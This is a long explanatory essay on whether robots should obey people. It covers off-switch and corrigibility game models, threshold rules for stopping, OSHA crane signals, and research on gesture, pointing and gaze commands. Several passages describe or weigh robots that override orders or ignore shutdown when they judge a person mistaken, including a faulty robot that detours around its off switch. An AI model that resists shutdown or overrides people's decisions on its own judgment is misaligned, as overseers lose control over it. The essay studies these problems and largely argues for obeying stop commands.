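If orders are only evidence, a robot may sometimes serve people better by disobeying them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues for this with a model in which a person gives an order at each step and the robot either follows it or does something else. The model assumes that the two share the same goal, that only the person knows what is good, that the robot can learn this from the orders, and that the person sometimes gives the wrong order.

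Under these assumptions, the best robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and they do equally well only if the person never gives a wrong order. The advantage comes from pooling the evidence. If someone has asked forty times for a lift to shoulder height and now says "higher" while reaching to lower the arm, they have probably picked the wrong word. But the robot gains nothing unless it sometimes disobeys, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that match what it would have done anyway.

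*The Off-Switch Game* asks when such a robot would let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that plans an action of unknown value U to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so

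value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and the right-hand side is the value of the better alternative to waiting. For example, suppose that the care robot gives a 70 per cent chance that raising the arm further is worth 4 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −6. Raising it at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2.8, because the person will allow the good lift and prevent the bad one.

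People make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. In this example, the robot should still wait unless the person decides wrongly more than about 39 per cent of the time. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the lift is good, that limit falls to about 7 per cent. As an extreme case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

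Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) later confirmed, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, that when a person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, worked out what the robot will do for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error.

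The original game assumes that the person has all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, while the robot knows which version the deletion code suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. The best plan is for the robot to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code. This plan earns an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 for always asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. Information is similarly divided between a care robot and the person it helps, since the person can feel the shoulder and the robot can measure the force on it. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more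 information can make the robot defer less often.

The original game also lasts only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, the robot does better to sit out the round and propose the other action next time than to shut down and forfeit the remaining 99 rounds. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a person who chooses "off" when "wait" is available means off. A care robot should therefore give people an easy way to say "not like that" as well as "stop".

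Freedman and Gleave also allowed for human error. They expect people to make more mistakes when judging longer plans, which would make the robot more willing to ignore an order to shut down. Finally, they assumed that answering questions burdens people, so the robot should sometimes act without asking. They think people would want this, since a household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion would be nearly useless. A more basic limitation is that the robot must already be trying to do what the person wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

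### When a possible need to stop is enough

Even a small chance of injury may be a good reason to stop. Let p be the probability that the person needs the robot to stop, H the benefit of stopping if they do, and C the cost of stopping if they don't. Compared with carrying on, stopping gains H with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is therefore the better choice on average when

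pH − (1 − p)C > 0

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic version as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), the same fraction written differently. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

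Now suppose that the care robot has a distress detector. The detector catches 90 per cent of real needs to stop and fires falsely in 2 per cent of the minutes when there is no need. A real need arises in 1 minute in 10,000. In a million minutes, there will be 100 real needs, of which the detector catches 90. It will also fire falsely in 2 per cent of the other 999,900 minutes, or 19,998 times. After an alarm, then,

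p = 90 / (90 + 19,998) ≈ 0.45%

| Response | Benefit if needed (H) | Cost if not (C) | Threshold | Worth doing after one alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | No |
| Slowing down | 500 | 1 | 0.20% | Yes |

The robot should slow down, although this prevents only half as much harm as a full stop. Helander and Karwan's formula gives the same answer. An alarm is 45 times as likely in a minute of real need as in any other minute (90 per cent against 2 per cent), which is above their threshold of about 20 for slowing down but below their threshold of about 50 for a full stop.

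A small change in the estimates would reverse the case against a full stop. If a real need arose in 1 minute in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, p would be about 0.56 per cent and the robot should stop. Nobody knows that rate so precisely, and the values of H and C are guesses too. Slowing down is a safer choice because it is worthwhile unless real needs are rarer than about 1 minute in 22,500.

Slowing down also gives the detector time for a second reading. A second alarm, if independent of the first, would raise p to about 17 per cent, far above the threshold for a full stop. But alarms in quick succession are rarely independent. Zhang and colleagues note that people can produce similar signals for different reasons. A detector that has mistaken someone's look of concentration for pain will probably do so again a minute later.

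The detector raises about 1.2 false alarms an hour, or roughly 200 for every real need. If the robot only slows down each time, the person may hardly notice. If it pauses and asks "Does that hurt?", they may start answering without thinking or get someone to turn the detector off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how frequent false alarms make operators distrust an alarm system and respond to it more slowly. The evidence from driving is mixed. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and some of the simulator studies the paper cites found that people complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

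### Should a robot obey some signals without inference?

The rival view is that a robot must obey certain signals, above all "stop", without first estimating whether the person is right. The two views usually lead to the same action. With H = 1,000 and C = 5, a robot that treats "stop" as evidence should still stop if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the person needs it to, and people seldom shout "stop" without reason. The views conflict when stopping has serious drawbacks, or when the robot is confident that the person is mistaken.

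That confidence may rest on a wrong model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. The person knows which it is and gives orders accordingly. But in one robot in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games. Averaged across all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game, more than the person can win in any single game. When Carey instead programmed the robot to obey every shutdown order, the person could gain 0.9 per game on average.

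A robot can also misread a person when it is wrong about what they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at a goal, even if these crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava, and drew badly wrong conclusions when they didn't take it. In the worst cases, errors of this kind led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. If the person in the stretching exercise cannot reach the off switch with their free hand, a robot that assumes they can will count every second without a press as a sign that they are content. People also differ in how much they show. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), eleven people taught a robot a dance, and three hardly reacted even to mistakes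 that they had noticed.

Defenders of inference reply that a robot can check its model. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot acting on its model could do worse than a blindly obedient one if the model left out things the person cared about. Including irrelevant things did little harm and made the robot more obedient. They suggest that the robot obey every order at first (the first ten in their simulation) while testing whether its model can make sense of them, and keep obeying if it can't. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe behaviour whenever a person does something its model rules out.

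These checks are worth having, but they can miss errors in the robot's basic categories. Carey gives the example of a robot that treats two different actions as one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period and may then perform the wrong action every time. If the right action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down. Carey therefore wants a small, separate module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The module needs no model of the person to detect a stop button, and although it needs a speech recogniser to detect a shout, it still does not have to judge whether the speaker is right.

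A module of this kind is an incomplete solution, because the rest of the robot may learn to avoid situations in which the module works. In one of Carey's games, a faulty robot takes a detour around the only place where the person can shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of added goals is enough to prevent such evasion in a one-round version of the off-switch game. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes building agents that have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals. The worry that a robot's models may be wrong seems a decisive reason to treat commands to stop as orders.

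Predictability is a separate reason for fixed rules. Someone who lets a robot lift their arm wants to know beforehand that "stop" will stop it. A robot that follows Milli and colleagues' approach becomes less obedient as it learns, so it may refuse an order after obeying the previous hundred. Testing "stop" on the first day would not show whether the robot will obey it later.

One reply is that a fixed response can be just as surprising, since a robot that always cuts its power at "stop" will drop the person it is carrying. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem of shutting down AI systems relative to particular circumstances, because different responses may be desirable in each. This is a good argument against having only one response, but engineers can fix a response for each situation in advance and tell people what it is. The robot then has to recognise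 whether it is carrying someone, which is much easier than judging whether they are right to want to stop. Jeon and colleagues themselves allow that designers of safety-critical systems such as driverless cars might need to limit in advance what the system can learn from its users.

The remaining objection would apply even if the robot's model were perfect. People are entitled to stop a stretch that would have done them good, because it is their arm. If an order matters only as evidence of what is good for the person, it adds nothing once the robot knows that. In a comment on the post co-written with Freedman, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI dismisses the request as reluctance to admit to such plain tastes. Gleave's concern is that the AI is too sure of itself, but the person should get chocolate even if the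 AI is right.

Defenders can reply that people also want to be obeyed, so the robot should add that to H. The robot would then stop in nearly every case. However, a large enough C could still outweigh the person's right to be obeyed, and somebody would have to choose how much that right counts. Defenders may say that this is as it should be, since the toddler in the driverless car has no right to stop it on a motorway. But that exception depends on who is giving the order, and people can settle it before the journey. It does not allow the car to overrule any passenger it judges to be mistaken.

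The right to be obeyed applies to a person's decisions. Because a wince is not a decision, the robot can weigh it as evidence without overruling anyone, as long as its response is modest, such as slowing down or asking. It can also learn from a command after obeying it. If the person says "stop" during a stretch just above shoulder height, the robot should halt at once and can then suggest a lower limit for the next one.

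## Gestures as commands

A robot has to recognise a command to obey it at once, and a gesture is harder to recognise than a pressed button. If the person in the stretching exercise lifts their free hand with the palm towards the robot, they may want it to stop, or they may be greeting a visitor who has just walked in behind it.

Gestures vary in how much they convey without words. A *conventional gesture*, such as a raised palm for "stop", has an agreed form and meaning. A *pointing gesture* picks out an object, a place or a direction. A *spontaneous gesture* has no agreed form or meaning, like the circles and chops people make in the air as they talk.

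A conventional gesture can stand alone as a command if the person directs it at the robot and the robot's designers have allowed for it. Pointing usually can't, because Searle's formula for a directive includes an action, and a finger aimed at a cup doesn't show whether to fetch the cup, fill it or leave it alone. An accompanying sentence normally supplies the action, though sometimes the task does. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that people can direct just by clicking on objects in its camera image, but this works only for simple jobs such as picking something up and putting it down.

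A spontaneous gesture is at most a cue. If someone says "lift it a bit" and holds their hands slightly apart, the gap may show the robot how far to lift. The same gesture in a conversation about fishing should not affect the robot.

### Hand signals on building sites

Crane operators routinely take commands by gesture. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets detailed requirements for signals in sections 1926.1417 to 1926.1422 of its construction rules. An employer must provide a signal person when the operator cannot fully see where the load is going, when something blocks the view in the direction of travel, or when the operator or the person handling the load decides that site conditions require one.

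Signallers who use their hands must use the standard signals described in OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*. For "stop", the signaller extends one arm horizontally to the side, palm down, and swings it back and forth. "Emergency stop" is the same movement with both arms. Pointing with an outstretched arm means "swing", and the operator swings the boom in that direction. If the standard signals are unworkable or do not cover the job, the signaller, the operator and the lift director (if there is one) must agree on others before they start.

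Signallers must also be qualified, which means knowing the signals and understanding how a crane and its load behave. According to OSHA's fact sheet *Subpart CC*, they must pass a practical test and an oral or written test. The employer must post a chart of the hand signals on the crane or near the lifting work.

Only one person at a time may signal to a crane. A signaller who is in contact with several cranes must identify the crane each signal is for before giving it, or use an equally effective method. If the operator and signaller lose contact, the operator must safely stop any work that depends on signals until they are back in contact and the signaller gives a proper signal that the operator understands.

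Stop signals are the exception to the one-signaller rule. Anyone who notices a safety problem must alert the operator or the signaller by giving the stop or emergency stop signal, and the operator must obey it "irrespective of who gives it". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices* likewise requires the operator to respond only to the appointed signaller but to obey a stop signal from any person. Operators also have the authority to stop and refuse to handle a load when they have a safety concern.

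The duty to obey a stop signal is in section 1926.1417(y). The wording quoted here comes from the 2012 edition of the federal code, and FindLaw's copy of section 1926.1419, current to January 2025, still refers to that duty. OSHA's web page for section 1926.1417, *Operation*, has a different paragraph in its place, apparently because of a copying mistake.

### Could a robot meet the same conditions?

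Programming a robot with a fixed set of signals is easier than teaching those signals to the people around it. A passer-by who sees a load about to hit someone probably doesn't know the crane signal for "stop" and will raise a palm, wave both arms or scream. A human operator would understand any of these, but a robot that recognised only the standard signal would carry on. Robots therefore need to accept many more gestures for stopping than for starting.

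To follow the rule about one signaller, a robot has to identify that person and keep track of them. On a building site, a marked vest or wristband could help.

The rule about lost contact may be the easiest to copy and the most useful. A robot can usually detect when a person's hands leave its camera's view, and can stop until they return. The signaller's presence then works rather like the enabling device, since it permits movement without starting it. However, the software may misread a signal that the camera sees clearly. The crane rule requires the operator to understand the signal before resuming, so a robot could announce what it has recognised ("raising the arm") and wait a moment before moving.

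Obeying a stop signal from anyone is the hardest condition to meet. The robot would have to watch everybody around it, including people behind it, and each person adds movements it could mistake for a signal. A crane operator can tell a warning from a stretch by looking at the person's face and what the load is doing. Without that judgement, a robot will either stop too often or miss some of the people trying to stop it.

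A rule about voice signals to cranes would also be worth borrowing. Each signal must give the function and direction, then the distance or speed, and then the function again with the word "stop", as in "hoist up, two metres, hoist stop". Similarly, "arm up, ten centimetres, arm stop" would give the care robot a stopping point, which "keep going" does not.

### The gestures people invent

Ordinary users have no signal chart, so researchers often ask them to make up gestures. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes the usual method, called a gesture elicitation study. Researchers present a function, such as "stop", and each participant proposes a gesture for it. They then group similar proposals, calculate how much the participants agree, and choose a gesture for each function. Reviewers have counted more than 267 such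 studies, with an average of 25 participants and 16 functions.

A common measure of agreement is the share of all possible pairs of participants who proposed the same gesture:

agreement rate = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of participants and nᵢ is the number who proposed gesture i. Imagine that 25 people propose gestures for "stop": 15 raise a palm, 6 cross their arms and 4 wave both hands. The rate is (210 + 30 + 12) / 600, or 0.42. Designers would normally choose the raised palm, but a robot that recognised nothing else would miss the first attempt of 10 people in 25. That may be acceptable for "turn left", because people can try again. For "stop", the designers should keep all three gestures.

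The signals people use vary somewhat by culture. In *Drone & Wo*, Jane E, Ilene E and colleagues (2017) repeated in China an American study of how people would naturally interact with a drone. People in both countries relied mainly on gesture, but the Chinese participants combined it with other kinds of signal more often. Participants also agreed closely on many of the interactions. Two countries are too few to show that any gesture for "stop" is universal. Even within one country, trained workers and passers-by may use different gestures, as the crane signal suggests.

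In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 124 people about signalling to a driverless car. Participants watched videos of nine predefined gestures and rated how applicable each was, from 1 to 7. A raised palm for "stop" scored highest, at 5.87, and 43 per cent of participants ranked it first. Two raised palms, for an emergency stop, scored 5.54. A circling arm, meant to direct the car around an obstacle, scored only 3.62. Most participants were Portuguese and 76 per cent were aged 20 to 24, so older people or people elsewhere might have answered differently.

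These methods show which gestures people think of when they have time to consider them. Someone whose sleeve has just caught in a robot's gripper may do something different, or may have no free hand. *On the Design of Human-Robot Collaboration Gestures* (2024), which reviews gestures for factory robots, notes that sign languages are well defined but hard to adapt to this work, and calls for better testing of recognition rates and social acceptance. Even a gesture that everyone would choose is of little use if the robot often fails to see it or people feel too silly to make it.

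### Pointing and speaking together

Pointing is most useful when words alone are vague. Several recent robots combine pointing with words using vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text together. Some use vision-language-action models, which also produce the robot's movements.

Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, keep the evidence from words and hand separate until the last step. A vision-language model lists the objects that the instruction might refer to and gives each a confidence score, c. The robot then works out how well the pointing fits each object, g, from the positions of the person's eyes and fingertip. It allows for errors in the person's own aim: the assumed error in the direction they see is about 2.5 degrees, which is roughly 9 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres. The robot's belief that the person means object h is

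b(h) = c(h) × g(h) / Σ c(k) × g(k)

where the sum runs over every object k on the list.

In 100 test scenes, the system found the right target 83 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without pointing and 51 per cent without words. The robot can also ask one yes-or-no question. In one trial, it gave two bottles probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41 and dropped the less likely objects before asking its question. With only those two left, the more likely bottle had a 57 per cent chance of being right. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile unless the inconvenience outweighs 43 per cent of the value of getting the task right. Across 24 trials on a wheeled humanoid, such questions raised the rate of successful plans from 83.3 to 91.7 per cent, a difference of only two trials.

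In *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), software draws a line from the person's index finger across the robot's camera image, and the robot's model uses the marked image to choose between a peach, a mango and a carrot. After picking up the object, the robot waits for the person to hold out an open palm and then hands it over. The robot completed the whole sequence in 24 of 30 trials, but never did so when it used the same underlying model without the drawn line and the accompanying text descriptions.

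Two other systems do not need to interpret hand gestures. Yanagida and colleagues had people click on a screen, and *Point What You Mean* (2025) marked the target on the image.

| Work | How people indicated the target | Success | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | Pointing by hand, with speech | 83% found the right target | 46% without pointing |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Pointing by hand | 87% moved to the right object | 47% without the drawn line and descriptions |
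| Yanagida and colleagues | Clicking on a screen | 100% completed tasks with unfamiliar kinds of object | 17% with words alone |
| *Point What You Mean* | A mark on the image | 95% completed the task | 25% with words alone |

The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but the high scores for clicks and marks suggest that robots can act well on a clearly indicated target, and that much of the remaining difficulty is working out where a finger is pointing.

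Timing adds to that difficulty. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve people who instructed a virtual robot by voice, gaze and pointing. Six said they looked or pointed after speaking rather than while speaking. A robot that checked the hand only while someone was saying "bring me that" would often have recorded the wrong direction.

### When hand and words pick out different objects

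If someone says "pass me the cup" while pointing at a bottle, IntenBot would probably suggest the cup first, because the instructions to its language model give voice priority over gaze and pointing. GIVE would choose the bottle, because its designers keep object names out of the text descriptions so that the drawn line determines the object.

MIGU would weigh the instruction and the gesture together. If the model scores the cup at 0.9 and the bottle at 0.1, and the pointing fits the bottle nine times better, the objects are equally likely and the robot has good reason to ask. If the pointing fits the bottle a hundred times better, the bottle's probability rises to about 92 per cent and the robot takes it without asking. But if the model leaves the bottle off its list because the person said "cup", the robot cannot choose it, however clearly the person points. The robot also avoids asking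 about features that the instruction already mentions. If someone asks for "the red cup" while pointing at a blue one, the robot would therefore not ask the obvious question, "Do you mean the red one?", though it might ask about the cup's position.

The experiments with MIGU and GIVE tested vague instructions, not contradictory ones, so they do not show which policy works best. The case for always trusting the voice is weak. In IntenBot's first study, none of the participants was a native English speaker, and mistakes in recognising their pronunciation made up 73 per cent of all errors, against about 2 per cent for pointing outside the allowed range. After the researchers corrected the pronunciation errors and a fault in how the system split up longer tasks, accuracy rose from 74 to 95 per cent. A better speech recogniser would make spoken commands more reliable, but a robot that often mishears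 people will serve them badly if it always favours their words over their gestures. When the choice is between a cup and a bottle, a short question takes little time and is usually the best response.

It is more serious when people use the same gesture for both "stop" and "go". Clérigo and colleagues asked people which gesture they would make with each of three spoken commands. For "Car, stop", 86 per cent chose the raised palm. For "Car, go ahead", 89 per cent chose a forward wave, but four people chose the raised palm. One participant pointed out that another pedestrian might take a gesture for "proceed" as an invitation to cross.

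Clérigo and colleagues recommend that when voice and gesture conflict, the car should enter a fail-safe state or take no action. These two responses can be opposites, because a car waiting at a crossing stays still if it takes no action, but a moving car may drive on towards someone with a raised palm. A better rule is that the car should obey "stop" whether it is spoken or gestured, as long as stopping is safe. If the person says "go ahead" with a palm raised, the car should wait.

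The same difference applies to uncertain signals. The prototype's speech software discards any command it recognises with less than 80 per cent confidence, on the principle that asking or doing nothing is safer than acting on an unintended request. That threshold makes sense for "go ahead", but it should usually be much lower for "stop", because an injury is much worse than a needless halt. The prototype treats even a clear "stop" as a request that the car may reject, rather than a command. A car may need to be able to reject such requests on a motorway, and police officers directing traffic raise a separate question of authority.

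### Waving to a friend

People often move their hands for reasons unrelated to robots, such as waving to friends, swatting flies or gesturing as they talk. Some standard crane signals resemble these everyday movements. Holding an arm out to the side with the thumb up means "raise boom", and clasping the hands at waist level is also a signal. A crane operator knows when the signaller is off duty, but a robot needs another way to tell whether a gesture is a command.

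One remedy is an opening signal, which shows that the next gesture or sentence is for the robot. IntenBot's users wear a ring with a button. Touching the button starts the voice recording, and pressing it captures where they are looking and pointing. In the driverless car survey, every spoken command began with "car", which serves the same purpose as identifying a crane before signalling to it. Opening signals suit commands that start a movement, but requiring one for a stop command is dangerous because a frightened person may forget the word and a passer-by won't be wearing the ring.

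Designers can also require people to hold a pose. MIGU accepts a pointing finger only if it stays fairly steady for three consecutive camera readings, and GIVE waits until a gesture has been stable for a full second. This filters out hands that are just passing through a pointing position, but it also filters out frantic waving, which someone in trouble may do. Even a calmly raised palm is recognised after a delay, and in one second a robot arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 25 centimetres.

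Interpreting the gesture can take much longer. GIVE's vision-language model takes about 4.7 seconds more, and the system runs it only once in each phase of the task, so it might never interpret a palm that someone raised while the robot was reaching for the peach. In a separate test, the model described the gesture correctly in 16 of 20 trials. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried using a vision-language model to recognise gestures other than pointing but gave up because it took over 40 seconds. Faster models will shorten these delays, but for now a stop gesture needs its own simple, quick detector that runs all the time.

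The third remedy is confirmation. IntenBot generates up to nine possible instructions, shows them three at a time and acts only on the one the person selects. In its reported accuracy, a command counts as understood if the right instruction appears anywhere in the list, so accuracy would be lower for a robot that acted on its first guess. Producing the list takes about 15 seconds, a tolerable delay for a task like fetching a drink from another room.

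When someone raises a palm, the robot should stop first and then confirm that they meant it to. If a person doing a stretching exercise with a robot arm was only waving to a visitor, they lose a few seconds. A thumbs up should not restart the arm unless the person and whoever set up the exercise had agreed that it would. Even then, the robot should check that the gesture wasn't meant for the visitor.

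## Looks and touches: instruction or incidental act

People who wave nearly always mean the wave for somebody, even if it is a visitor and not the robot, but most looks and touches are not meant for anyone. People look at things to see them, and they touch things to steady themselves or because they misjudged a distance. In the stretching exercise, the person may glance at the robot's arm dozens of times and lean on it twice without wanting it to do anything.

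An eye tracker or a force sensor can give the same reading whether or not the person wants something. But a robot that ignored looks and touches would miss a lot of useful information, because a look often shows which object someone is about to ask for, and a push can show where they want the robot's arm more precisely than a sentence could.

### The Midas touch problem

Computer scientists met this problem before roboticists did. In *What You Look At Is What You Get*, Jacob (1990) described experiments at the US Naval Research Laboratory with computers that people controlled by eye. Jacob found the obvious design, moving the mouse pointer wherever the user looks, unworkable because people expect to be able to look at an item without the look meaning anything. Having things happen at a glance is pleasant at first, but before long, "Everywhere you look, another command is activated". Jacob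 called this the Midas Touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold.

Eye movements offer few clues to what the user wants. The eyes jump from point to point, rest on each for about 200 to 600 milliseconds, and jitter slightly even when people think they are staring steadily. Jacob concluded that a computer cannot in general distinguish looks meant to request something from other looks, and so tried remedies for particular situations. One was *dwell time*, where the computer acts only after the gaze has rested on an object for a set period. Another was to require a second signal, such as pressing a button while looking at the object. Jacob rejected blinking as the second signal because people would then have to think about when they blinked.

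On one test display, users looked at ships on a map and the computer showed details of whichever ship they had looked at last. A dwell time of 150 to 250 milliseconds gave excellent results, although many idle glances last longer than that. A wrong selection did no harm, since the details of the next ship replaced it at once. When a mistake was harder to undo, Jacob required the button. A dwell time of more than three quarters of a second was never useful by itself, because people don't normally stare at one spot for so long and began to suspect that the computer had crashed. (Eye-typing systems, which some people with paralysis rely on, have used dwell times of up to a second.)

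Jacob's rule was to require more evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. The rule suits robots too, but few robot actions are as easy to undo as changing the text on a screen. If a robot arm swings towards a cup because someone glanced at the cup, the arm can swing back, but it can't undo knocking the cup over. IntenBot's ring is a modern version of Jacob's button, because it records where people are looking only when they press it.

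### Reaching before the request

Gaze is an attractive signal because, as *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* points out, people look at the objects they are going to handle before their hands begin to move. The paper suggests using gaze to help a robot guess the goal of someone steering it with a joystick. The person still gives commands through the joystick, and their gaze supplements those commands.

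In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) let a robot arm start moving based on gaze alone. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and ordered fruit smoothies by asking aloud for five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of twelve. Each participant ordered once from a robot that waited for each request and once from a robot that tried to anticipate it.

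The anticipating robot used a classifier trained on 276 episodes in which one person had asked another for sandwich ingredients. For each item, the classifier considered how many times the customer had glanced at it, how long the first glance lasted, how long all the glances lasted in total, and whether the customer had looked at it last. When the classifier's confidence that the customer wanted a particular fruit reached 0.36, the robot planned a movement towards it. At 0.43, the robot carried out part of the movement, and it went further as the confidence rose. It also combined the predictions from the previous half-second, giving less weight to older ones, so that a single stray glance would not divert the arm. The robot did not grasp a fruit until the customer asked for it, because Huang and Mutlu wanted it to recover easily from mistakes.

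| | Average time from request to grasp |
| --- | --- |
| Robot that waited | 8.80 seconds |
| Robot that anticipated, all requests | 6.29 seconds |
| Prediction right | 5.40 seconds |
| Prediction wrong | 7.41 seconds |

In data from 24 people, the anticipating robot saved an average of 2.5 seconds per fruit. Its predictions were right for only 67 of 120 requests (56 per cent), though random guessing would have been right about 10 per cent of the time. In 8 of the failures, the customer had not looked at any fruit before asking, so the robot had no looks to base a prediction on. In another 18, the customer had looked at other fruits but apparently not at the one they wanted. They may have chosen it earlier, or the eye tracker may have missed the look.

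The robot was faster than the system it was compared with even when its prediction was wrong. In many of these cases, the predicted fruit was next to the right one, so the arm was already close. This benefit depends on the robot not grasping a fruit on the basis of a prediction alone. Suppose it had grasped every fruit it predicted, saving 4 seconds when it was right but losing 10 when it was wrong, because it had to put the fruit back. With 67 right predictions, 45 wrong ones and 8 requests without a prediction, it would have lost an average of about 1.5 seconds per fruit.

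Eight customers said they preferred the robot that anticipated their choice, and two preferred the one that waited. One of the two found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other objected after it set off in the wrong direction. A third customer said the robot had moved toward what they were looking at before they had decided. That is a more serious worry than lost time, because an arm already reaching for the mango may nudge an undecided person into asking for mango.

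### EDITH

In the smoothie experiment, the words always named the fruit, so the robot could check its guess against them. In *EDITH* (June 2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues worked with instructions that are useless without an accompanying look or gesture, such as "Give me that driver" in front of a table full of screwdrivers. The user wears smart glasses that send the robot first-person video, the position of the user's gaze in it, and the user's speech.

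EDITH divides the work between two AI models. A vision-language model regularly receives the latest stretch of video, with the person's gaze marked and their words captioned. It writes a list of tasks, each with a detailed instruction and a keyframe, the video frame in which the person's look or gesture is clearest. If it finds no sign that the person wants anything, it adds nothing to the list. A vision-language-action model then carries out the tasks in order, using each keyframe to identify the object.

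Lee and colleagues tested the robot on three jobs:

- *Serving muffins.* The person asked for three of six closely packed muffins in one sentence while pointing at each, and the robot had to put them on a plate in the person's hand.
- *Sorting tumblers.* The person pointed at two of five tumblers and at the basket where each should go.
- *Passing tools.* While assembling a stand, the person asked for a screwdriver and later for a metal part, glancing at each.

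Four people each ran every job twelve times. EDITH completed 48.6 per cent of the trials and 75.9 per cent of the steps. Robots that received only the vague words succeeded in fewer than 7 per cent of trials. A robot that received full descriptions of the objects succeeded in 38.9 per cent, but it used a single model for the whole job, so its lower score does not prove that looks are better than words. The clearest evidence that the keyframe helps comes from the muffin task, where removing it lowered EDITH's success rate by 41.7 percentage points. Taking the frame from the robot's camera instead of the glasses lowered the rate by the same amount, because it was hard to tell from the robot's side of the table which muffin the finger was pointing at.

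A rival method always chose the keyframe at which the person said "this" or "that" and selected whatever they were looking at. It often picked the wrong muffin because people were already looking at the next one by the time they said "this". Half of IntenBot's users reported the opposite habit of looking or pointing after they spoke. No fixed delay would suit everyone, which is a good reason to have a model interpret the whole scene.

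To test distraction, Lee and colleagues had people check a text message before asking for each muffin. The fixed rule's success rate fell from 22.9 to 12.5 per cent, while EDITH did slightly better with the phone than without it. This is encouraging, but a phone is easy to discount because it isn't something the robot is asked to serve. A long, hungry look at a fourth muffin that the person has decided not to have would be harder to discount.

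The person also spoke in all three jobs, so the experiments show only that looks and gestures can complete a spoken instruction. The design would allow a look to create a task by itself, but nobody has shown how often this would create a task the person didn't want. Such mistakes could be awkward to correct because the published procedure adds tasks to the list and removes finished ones but has no step for cancelling a task.

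### How a robot arm feels a push

A robot arm can detect touch without any skin. It has a model of how much torque (turning force) each joint needs in order to hold up the arm and move it as planned. If a joint needs more or less than that, something outside the robot is probably pushing on it:

outside torque = measured torque − torque that the movement requires

To convert this into a force, the robot also has to know where the contact is. In the simplest case, with one joint and a push at right angles to the arm, the force is the torque divided by the distance from the joint. An unexplained torque of 5 newton-metres could come from a push of 10 newtons half a metre from the joint or 20 newtons a quarter of a metre from it. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, used a depth camera to find where the person was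 touching the arm.

The robot's own work also produces forces. An arm wiping a table presses on it, and the robot must not mistake that force for a person's touch. Lippi and colleagues therefore recorded the wiping movement five times with nobody touching the robot, built a statistical profile of the usual forces, and subtracted it, leaving forces that presumably came from a person.

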